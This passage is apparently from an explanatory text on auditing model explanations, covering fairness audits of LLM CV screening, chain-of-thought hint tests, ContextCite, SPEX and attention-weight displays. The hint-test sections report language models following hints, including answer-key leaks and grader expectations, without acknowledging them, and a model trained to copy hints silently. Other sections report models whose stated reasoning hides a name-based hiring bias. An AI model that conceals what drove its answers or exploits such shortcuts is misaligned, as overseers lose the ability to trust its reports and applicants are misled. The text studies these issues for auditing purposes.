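L is the steepest slope the model can have. Without such a limit, the auditor could miss a narrow spike in the output between her queries. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five queries give her a 92% chance of detecting the effect. For ten features that can change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, she would need about 20,000 queries to have a chance of over 90%. This is still practical for a computer, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so she has to test only a few features at a time.

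### Checking the scores

When a direct test isn't practical and the lender has to use a scoring method, it can check the method in three further ways.

One way to check an explanation method is to replace the model's learned numbers with random ones and compute the scores again. The new model has learned nothing, so the explanation should change. This check can detect image methods that produce little more than an outline of the objects, which looks convincing whether or not the network is trained. Passing shows only that a method's scores depend on the model, not that they are right.

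The lender can also remove the features that the method ranks highest, train a new model without them and measure how much accuracy falls. This check is called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing the same number of features at random. Retraining avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs because the new model learns from the altered data.

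For the lender, a model retrained without missed payments would make 127.5 wrong decisions per 1,000, up from 117.5. But if the records of moves match the missed payments exactly, the new model will use the moves instead and make no extra mistakes. The method would then seem wrong to have ranked missed payments highly, even though the original model depends on them. To avoid this, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together.

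Retraining can change the ranking of features on real data too. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and tested a random forest they had already trained, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled values. Other features, such as the time of year, presumably carry much of the same information.

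The most direct check is to plant a dependency and see whether the method detects it. An auditor could make a copy of the loan model that also refuses anyone who has moved but has neither a missed payment nor high debt. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 applicants have moved, and all 10 fit this description. If they are no more likely to default than similar people who haven't moved, the copy's reliance on R will be 0.97. Shuffling R misses the planted rule and makes the model slightly more accurate, because it reassigns some of the moves to people whom the rule doesn't affect. Changing R for each applicant separately would instead reverse all 10 refusals.

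Borgonovo and colleagues tested their own methods on a planted formula, using Hooker and Mentch's ten features. They calculated the correct score for each feature, which is what it adds to the rest. Raising the correlation between two of the features to 0.9 lowers the correct score for each from 0.167 to 0.033. Ordinary shuffling left the scores near 0.167 in linear models and neural networks and raised them in random forests. The limited shuffle came close to 0.033 in the linear models and networks, but varied more in the forests. Two other scores, which the team had derived from a type of plot designed to avoid unrealistic inputs, did not recover the correct values.

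Even when testers plant a known formula in the data, they still have to define the correct ranking of features. Hooker and Mentch judged the original rankings against the weights in the formula, where the two correlated features count as much as the other three. Borgonovo and colleagues judged theirs by what each feature adds, which makes the same two features almost unimportant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, and differing definitions like these may be one reason. A lender should plant the kind of dependency its auditor is worried about and choose the method that finds it.

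## Input tests on language models

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to screen CVs for its own vacancies. The model's input is a prompt made up of instructions followed by the text of a CV. An auditor can still change part of the input and see how the output changes, but this is harder with prompts.

Words interact more than the features in the loan formula. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each sound negative alone, but together they express praise. Deleting a word often leaves a sentence that nobody would write, much like a loan applicant who could not exist. The same prompt can also get different answers, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. The owners of many leading models let outsiders see only the outputs.

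### Comparing pairs of prompts

The auditor can avoid broken grammar by replacing words instead of deleting them. To find out whether the model treats applicants differently because of their names, she follows these steps:

1. She makes two versions of each CV that differ only in the name. She uses many names for each group, because any one name may also suggest an age or a social class.
2. She puts both versions into the exact prompt that the lender uses.
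3. She sends each prompt several times, in separate conversations.
4. She compares how often each version gets an interview.

Take the simplest audit, with 500 pairs and one run of each prompt. In 30 pairs, only the version with the first group's name gets an interview. In 12 pairs, only the other version does. The remaining 458 pairs get the same decision twice, so they say nothing about which group the model favours. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the paired statistic is

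(b − c) / √(b + c) = 18 / √42 ≈ 2.8

If names made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap in interview rates is 18/500, or 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, calculated with the formula for comparing two models on the same cases.

The evidence here is the imbalance between the two directions, not the total of 42 flips. If the auditor sent 500 pairs of identical inputs, random variation might still produce 24 flips, about 12 in each direction. She should run this comparison too, because it shows how much the model's answers vary when the input stays the same.

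Repeating each prompt ten times gives a better estimate of how the model treats each CV, but the sample is still 500 CVs, not 5,000. The auditor should average the runs for each version first, then compare the 500 pairs of averages. She also needs enough CVs, because with 100 pairs and flips of 6 and 2, the statistic would be only 1.4, which chance could easily produce. If she tests 20 different attributes, she should expect about one to pass the usual threshold of 1.96 even if none of them affects the model's output.

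### Hiring prompts with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this kind of audit with real CVs from information technology, changing the names to signal race and gender. They tested commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, and the main results are averages over those wordings.

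With a simple prompt, the instruction seemed to work. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. These are the results for race when the company was Meta:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple, with a yes/no answer | About 2 percentage points or less |
| Company details added, with a yes/no answer | 6 to 9 points in the commercial models, up to 11 in the open ones |
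| Company details added, with written reasoning before the answer (commercial models) | No measurable gap |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returned |

Across all settings, the average gap reached 12 points, and some wordings of the instruction produced gaps of up to 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

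Removing names from CVs may not solve the problem. The models also favoured anonymous candidates who listed an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. Race probably explains much of this gap, since it shrank when the researchers suppressed the open models' internal signals for race, though a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

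These models are no longer the newest, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the lender shouldn't assume that its own model has a gap of the same size or even in the same direction. It should audit the full prompt it uses, and repeat the audit whenever it changes the wording or the model.

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasoning revealed the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a reason in the commercial models' justifications. The researchers then examined a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason at length, in a setting where Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision for 63 CVs, and the reasoning never mentioned that signal. Some of those flips may have been random, leaving nothing to mention, but the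 gap in interview rates was too large for chance to explain them all.

### Adding a hint and reading the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often treat this chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects that a model's explanation is just more output. The model produces it word by word, without access to a record of how it calculated the answer.

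This is a good reason not to assume that an explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show how often explanations go wrong. Hint tests try to measure that. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the clue. The acknowledgment rate, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) sets out formally, is

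switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

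Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six types of hint on newer models specially trained in reasoning. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then ran a larger test with 12 open models, 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size didn't predict these rates well. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the supplier may have updated the model, and the judge may have applied a looser standard, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more open about using hints.

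Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the judging method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. In the strict method, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The looser method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
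|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Unauthorised access to the answer key shows this" | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the looser method and seventh under the strict judge. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same hints and the same judge.

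Users may not see the acknowledgment. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the lender's system showed staff only the final answer, they would miss most of these acknowledgments.

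### Hints that take work to use

A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its working if using the hint takes several steps of calculation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini models rarely followed such hints without showing the working in their reasoning.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 science questions that it could usually get right without help. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, and the complex one hid it in an arithmetic problem. Because a model sometimes picks the hinted answer by chance, they measured

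excess = rate of following the hint without mentioning it − rate of choosing that answer with no hint

All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, although its complex hints were of a different type. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always said so.

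This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor models doing difficult work. But a model might not follow a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because having to write out the steps makes it less likely to follow the hint, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Screening CVs is also more like the simple case, because a model can be influenced by a name without writing out any calculation.

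Training can make a model take more shortcuts that it doesn't mention in its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed even the wrong hints, but it seldom mentioned any hints in its reasoning. The training rewarded right answers, and the model could get most of those by copying the hints.

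### What an unmentioned hint proves

If adding a hint changes a model's answers far more often than chance would, the answers depend on the hint. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it omits something that affected the answers. Other parts of the reasoning may still be true.

The acknowledgment rate covers only the answers that a hint changed, not all of a model's reasoning. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to 1,000 questions. It changes 200 answers, and the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases. The acknowledgment rate is 25%, but that doesn't mean 75% of the model's reasoning is unfaithful. The test found 150 omissions in 1,000 answers, and it doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful in the 800 cases where the hint didn't change the answer.

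*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an omission may only make an explanation incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each hinted question. When a small Gemma model was given the professor hint, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. But extra attempts made little difference in the small models when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, so incompleteness can't easily explain those omissions.

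They also tested whether reasoning that left out the hint still affected the answer. They took reasoning that a model had written with the hint in the prompt and placed it after the original question, without the hint. They then calculated

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, with the new reasoning) − P(hinted answer, with the original reasoning)

For the professor hint, the small models' indirect effect was above zero on every task. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. The judge that checked for mentions of the hint was weak, with only 36% of its positive verdicts correct, but the results of the other tests still held for explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

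This is a good objection to calling all such reasoning unfaithful, but it wouldn't help a rejected job applicant much. If her name changed the decision, reasoning that discusses only her experience would mislead her, even if every word of it affected the result. She would also get only one explanation rather than the best of 16.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that developers can monitor a model through its written reasoning if the reasoning contains enough information for that purpose, even if it leaves some things out. This fits the results for complex hints. A monitor may find a long and dangerous plan in the reasoning even when an auditor looking for a small bias finds nothing.

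*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions with no artificial hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to suit each one.

The lender should treat the model's stated reasons as suggestions to test. If the model says it rejected a candidate because of a gap in employment, the auditor can fill the gap in the CV and rerun the prompt several times. If the rejection rate doesn't change, the stated reason probably didn't matter. If it does, the reason is real, but the model may have left out others.

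### Scoring the passages of a long prompt

Paired prompts work when the auditor already suspects something. If a language model is given a 98-sentence file and writes "The applicant has a history of arrears", the auditor may instead want to know which sentences led to that statement. Removing each sentence in turn would take 98 runs and could miss a fact that the file states twice.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences instead. For each shortened file, the program doesn't ask for a new answer. It calculates the probability that the model would have written the original statement, which avoids random variation between runs. It then fits a surrogate model, much as LIME does:

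log odds of the original statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here vᵢ is 1 if the program kept sentence i and 0 if the program removed it. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's score, and b is a starting value.

Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.90 with the full file, 0.50 without the sentence about a missed payment, and 0.75 without the one about a final demand. In log odds these are 2.2, 0 and 1.1, so the two sentences have weights of 2.2 and 1.1. If the surrogate is right, removing both sentences gives log odds of −1.1, or a probability of 0.25. The auditor can check this with one more run.

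Ordinary fitting would need at least 99 runs to determine 99 numbers. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because usually only a few sentences affect any one statement. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a file of 98 sentences, and the surrogate's predictions closely matched the model's real behaviour. Two of the sentences were mainly responsible for the model's statement.

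Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original statement fell. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on summaries and two kinds of question answering. They concluded that ContextCite identified the responsible passages effectively compared with other methods, including adding up attention weights.

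A citation written by a chatbot is supposed to support the chatbot's statement, while a ContextCite score shows what led the model to make it. If the file contains "no arrears since 2019" and the model misreads this as a history of arrears, no sentence supports the statement, but the auditor may still find the misread sentence by its high score. The main practical limit is that the program needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

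### Finding words that work together

ContextCite gives each sentence one score, so it can't represent two passages that matter only in combination. This problem is worse with single words. Here are some invented scores for how positive a model finds the review quoted earlier:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 2 |
| Her acting … fails to impress | −2 |
| Her acting never … to impress | −2 |
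| Her acting … to impress | 0 |

Let N be 1 if "never" is present and −1 if it is hidden, and let F do the same for "fails". The formula that reproduces all four scores is

score = −0.5 + 0.5N + 0.5F + 1.5NF

The pair "never" and "fails" has three times the weight of either word. A method with one score per word would not capture this and would give both words mildly positive scores.

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so a program can't test them all. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get round this by assuming that only a few terms have large weights and that each involves only a few words. Their program works in three stages:

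1. It hides carefully chosen sets of words and combines the results so that each total is the sum of many weights. Since few weights are large, many totals contain only one that matters.
2. It repeats the tests with chosen words switched between hidden and visible. A term's weight changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words, so the pattern of signs identifies the words. The program reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.
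3. It subtracts the weights it has found from the other totals. This can leave more totals with a single large weight, so it repeats the search.

The number of queries is about

C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂(n)

where n is the number of inputs. C is the number of separate test designs, 2ᵇ is the number of totals in each, and t determines how many words a term can involve and how much noise the code can correct. With the researchers' settings of C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, a text of 1,000 words needs about 38,000 queries. That is a lot for one document, but testing every subset would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

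To measure accuracy, Kang and colleagues hid 10,000 random sets of words in each text and compared SPEX's predictions with the model's real outputs. They used

R² = 1 − squared error of the predictions / squared variation in the outputs

where 1 means perfect prediction. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods such as SHAP and LIME that score each word separately. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 inputs.

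*ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up designed to need fewer queries, examined how many terms an explanation has to keep. For reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms were often enough to predict the model's outputs nearly as well as a much larger set. Two hundred terms is a tiny share of the possible combinations but still too many for most people to read, so an auditor would start with the largest terms.

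These methods still hide words, so the model may react to the broken sentence as well as to the missing meaning. Once SPEX has identified "never fails", the auditor can replace the phrase with "always manages" and with "often fails", and compare the results. All three sentences are normal English, so any difference is much more likely to come from the meaning.

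## What attention weights are and how they are displayed

SPEX may need tens of thousands of queries to find the words that influenced one output. Attention weights seem to offer the same information with far fewer queries, because a language model computes them every time it runs. An analyst only has to record and display them, but needs to know what the weights do to read the display correctly.

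### How a network computes the weights

A network stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in its input, such as a word or a patch of an image. From this vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine where a position gets information from, and values are the information it gets. Attention updates each position in three steps:

1. It compares the position's query with every position's key, by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. After scaling, this gives a score for each key.
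2. It turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each position's value by that position's weight and adds up the results.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote this for all positions at once as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d is the length of each key. Softmax, which is step 2, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

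Suppose a network is updating the word "payments" in "never missed payments", and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. To keep the example short, each value is a single number.

| Word | Score | e^score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.67 |
| missed | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| payments | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1 | | 2.06 |

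A heat map of the attention weights would show "never" as the darkest word, but "payments" contributes most to the result because its value is so large.

The weights are also relative. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0, so a high weight means that a word matched the query better than the other words did, not that it matched well. Even if no word is useful, the weights must add up to 1, so some word or punctuation mark will still get a large one.

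Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the keys in our example had length 64, the sums of products before the division would be 16, 8 and 0. Using those sums as scores would give "never" 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights slow down training, because they barely respond to small changes in the scores.

### Translation, captions and medical records

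Researchers first used attention of this kind to improve translation. Earlier translation networks compressed each sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a vector for each English word instead. For each French word, their network mixed these vectors using a new set of weights.

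"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" displays the weights as a grid, with a column for each English word, a row for each French word and lighter squares for larger weights. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the light squares linked "zone" to "Area", "économique" to "Economic" and "européenne" to "European". For the "l'" in "l'homme", the network used both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the next word.

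Anyone who knows both languages can check an alignment like this. A heat map of a loan applicant's letter is much harder to check, because nobody has a list of the words that should have mattered. Even in translation, the vector for "Area" also contained information about the words around it, so a large weight on that vector did not refer to "Area" alone.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to photographs. For each word of a caption, its network gave a weight to each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. The researchers enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it to make smooth bright areas over the picture. They reported that these areas matched human intuition well and could suggest why a caption was wrong.

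The maps' smooth edges come from the blurring, and neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the photograph. Training also affected the maps, because it penalised the network unless each cell's weights added up to about 1 over the whole caption. A cell could therefore appear bright partly because the network had not used it yet.

In medicine, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from patients' records of past visits. One network gives visit j a weight αⱼ, and another gives it a vector βⱼ that adjusts the details of the visit. The contribution of code k, such as a diagnosis or a drug, is then

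αⱼ × W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

where eₖ is the code's vector, ⊙ multiplies matching numbers and W turns the result into a score for heart failure. These contributions and a constant add up to the final score. Choi and colleagues point out that αⱼ alone shows which visit was influential but not why.

An attention weight can't be negative, so it can't show whether a visit raised or lowered the predicted risk, but the contributions can. When the researchers added two heart drugs to one patient's record, the drugs made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%.

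RETAIN's AUC was 0.8705, compared with 0.7900 for logistic regression and 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step. But the networks that produce α and β are black boxes, and each code's contribution is calculated with their outputs held fixed. If a doctor deleted one code, the networks would compute new weights, so the predicted risk might not change by the amount of that code's contribution.

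### Heads, layers and the residual path

Vaswani and colleagues created the transformer by dropping the recurrent network and using attention to move all information between positions. Each layer runs several copies of the attention calculation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The part of the original transformer that reads the input has 6 layers of 8 heads. For a text of 100 words, each head computes 100 × 100 weights, so the 48 heads produce 480,000. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might also make models more interpretable, because different heads seemed to do different jobs, many of them related to grammar.

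Attention also doesn't replace a position's old vector. The network adds the mixed values to it:

new vector = normalise(old vector + mixed values)

This direct route for the old vector is called the residual path. Each layer then processes every position separately with a small network and adds the result to that position's vector. A heat map of attention weights shows neither the residual path nor the small network's contribution.

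The residual path carries most of the information. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each new vector into a part from the position itself and a part from all other positions, and compared their lengths. In BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, the share from other positions is 97% when calculated from attention weights alone. It averages about 19% when the calculation also includes the values, the residual path and the normalisation, and 16% in a similar model, RoBERTa-base. They didn't measure the small networks that follow attention, but these results show that a heat map of attention weights overstates how much each layer mixes the words.

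The mixing still builds up from layer to layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found that a word contributes steadily less to its own position in deeper layers of BERT, although it usually remains the largest single contributor. A large weight on the "payments" position in a late layer is therefore a weight on a mixture of "payments" and its context, which a display that labels the position with the original word doesn't show.

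### Displays of one head or many

The simplest display is a heat map for a single head, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. BertViz, the tool described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), can also draw the weights as lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) uses BertViz to show a head in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that mainly links each word to the one before it. A word's position in the sentence explains this pattern better than its importance does.

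Other displays show many heads at once. BertViz can show them as small pictures in a grid, with a row for each layer. *AttentionViz* (2023) also uses a grid, for models with 12 layers of 12 heads, but it plots queries and keys as points instead of showing the weights for one sentence. These plots make it easier to find patterns in what a head does across many inputs, but they are less useful for explaining a single prediction.

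An analyst can average the heads' weights to get a single picture. But if one head gives "never" a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which describes neither head. *GMAR* (2025) gives some heads more influence on the average than others, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that can't affect the output. If "missed" and "payments" had the same value in our example, the network could divide their combined weight of 0.335 between them in any way without changing the output. Weights can always be changed without affecting the output when a text has more positions than there are numbers in each of a head's values, which is 64 in BERT. In BERT, the subtraction removed large peaks on punctuation and on a marker that separates passages. The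 remaining numbers can be negative, so they are no longer shares.

### Attention rollout

A heat map of a late layer shows where that layer's information came from, but not which input words it started with. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace it back. For each layer, rollout averages the heads into one table of weights, W, and combines it with the residual path:

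A = 0.5W + 0.5I

I is a table in which each position gives all its weight to itself. Rollout then multiplies the tables, from the last layer L down to the first:

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Here are some invented weights for a two-layer network that reads "never late":

| Layer and position | Weight on "never" | Weight on "late" | "Never" after adding I | "Late" after adding I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
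| Layer 1, "never" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "late" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Layer 2, "never" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Layer 2, "late" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Information from "never" can reach the final "late" position by two routes. It can move there in layer 1 and stay, which gives 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or it can stay in its own position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which gives 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The rollout weight is the sum, 0.33. The layer 2 heat map alone would show a weight of only 0.10 for "never", because most of the information that reaches "late" moved there in layer 1.

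In a small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer, while rollout still highlighted particular words. But rollout leaves out the values, the normalisation and the small networks, and it always weights attention and the residual path equally. Judging by Kobayashi and colleagues' figure of 19%, this equal weighting greatly overstates attention's contribution in BERT.

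Rollout can also become uninformative in deep networks. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers to predict people's ages from 72 health measurements. They measured how much weight you would have to move to turn one row into another. In our example this is 0.42, because the final weights on "never" are 0.75 and 0.33. In their models, the largest difference between rows was 0.17 with 3 layers and less than 0.000002 with 20, although the predictions were about equally accurate. With 20 layers, rollout therefore gives practically the same weights for every position.

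Rollout also can't answer a contrastive question. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in image classifiers, rollout doesn't depend on which category scores highest. A doctor who asked why a network diagnosed one disease and not another would get the same map for both.

Rollout has a further problem with chatbots, because each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The first word always gives all its weight to itself, so weight tends to collect there as rollout multiplies the layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias the results towards early words unless analysts corrected for it. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text about images, weight collected on the last two patches of the image instead, perhaps also because of this restriction to earlier positions.

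### How the analyst's choices change the picture

The same "never late" network can produce very different answers to the question of how much "never" matters at the "late" position:

| Display | Weight on "never" |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 only | 0.60 |
| Layer 2 only | 0.10 |
| Average of the two layers | 0.35 |
| Rollout without the residual path | 0.62 |
| Standard rollout | 0.33 |
| Rollout with 20% attention and 80% residual path | 0.14 |

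All six calculations are correct, and the last is closest to the balance Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT. An analyst who published only the fourth would make "never" look more than four times as important as it does in the last.

Choosing a head gives even more freedom. Suppose a model has 144 heads and each gives its largest weight to a random word in a 50-word letter. The chance that at least one head picks out any particular word is

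1 − (49/50)^144 ≈ 95%

An analyst who suspects that the model relied on the word "moved" could therefore probably find a head that highlights it, even if no head influenced the decision. As with input tests, the lender should choose the layer, the head or average, and the position in advance, and publish these choices with the picture.

### Who can read the weights

Analysts can record the attention weights of any model they can download and run, including GPT-2, BERT, and the open Gemma and Mistral models from the hiring audit. Recording can be slow for long texts, because a single head computes 100 million weights for 10,000 words if every position can use every other. Software that runs models quickly often avoids storing the weights, so analysts may need to switch to a slower setting.

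The commercial models in that audit, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, run on their owners' servers and return text but not attention weights. A lender that rents one of them can't make a heat map of its attention weights. Running the same CV through an open model would show the open model's weights, not those of the model that rejected the applicant.

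## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A network uses its attention weights to make a prediction, so the darkest words in a heat map of those weights could be the reasons for the prediction. In 2019 several researchers tested whether they are. They mostly used recurrent networks with one or two layers of attention, which are much simpler than today's language models and easier to analyse.

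### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on tasks such as classifying film reviews, identifying diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles. Their main model used a recurrent network to process each text in both directions, then used attention to combine the word vectors.

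They compared the weights with two other measures. The first removed each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. The second used the gradient for each word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order − share that they put in opposite orders

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. These are some of the averages, with a range where the two predicted categories differed:

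| Task | Attention and removal, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball messages | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings agreed much more in the simple network, which processes each word separately before attention combines them.

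Jain and Wallace warned that neither removal nor gradients give the true importance of a word. They also acknowledged that the arbitrary ranking of a text's many irrelevant words could lower τ. But that should also have lowered the agreement between removal and gradients, which usually agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

### Different weights with the same prediction

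For their second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text 100 times and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the network's output was 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling typically changed the output by 0.006.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. For this review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. Someone who saw only the second heat map would give a different reason for the same prediction.

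Such weights were easy to find for many texts. The main exception was the summaries of patients whom the network identified as diabetic, for which changing the weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in those summaries were strong evidence of diabetes, so the network needed to give them enough weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but not the second. The parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parts and chosen new ones for each text separately. An average film review has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights and had only one output to preserve, which makes it unsurprising that many combinations worked. Nobody had shown that a single network would produce the new weights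 for every review, so the weights did not amount to a rival model.

### Stricter tests

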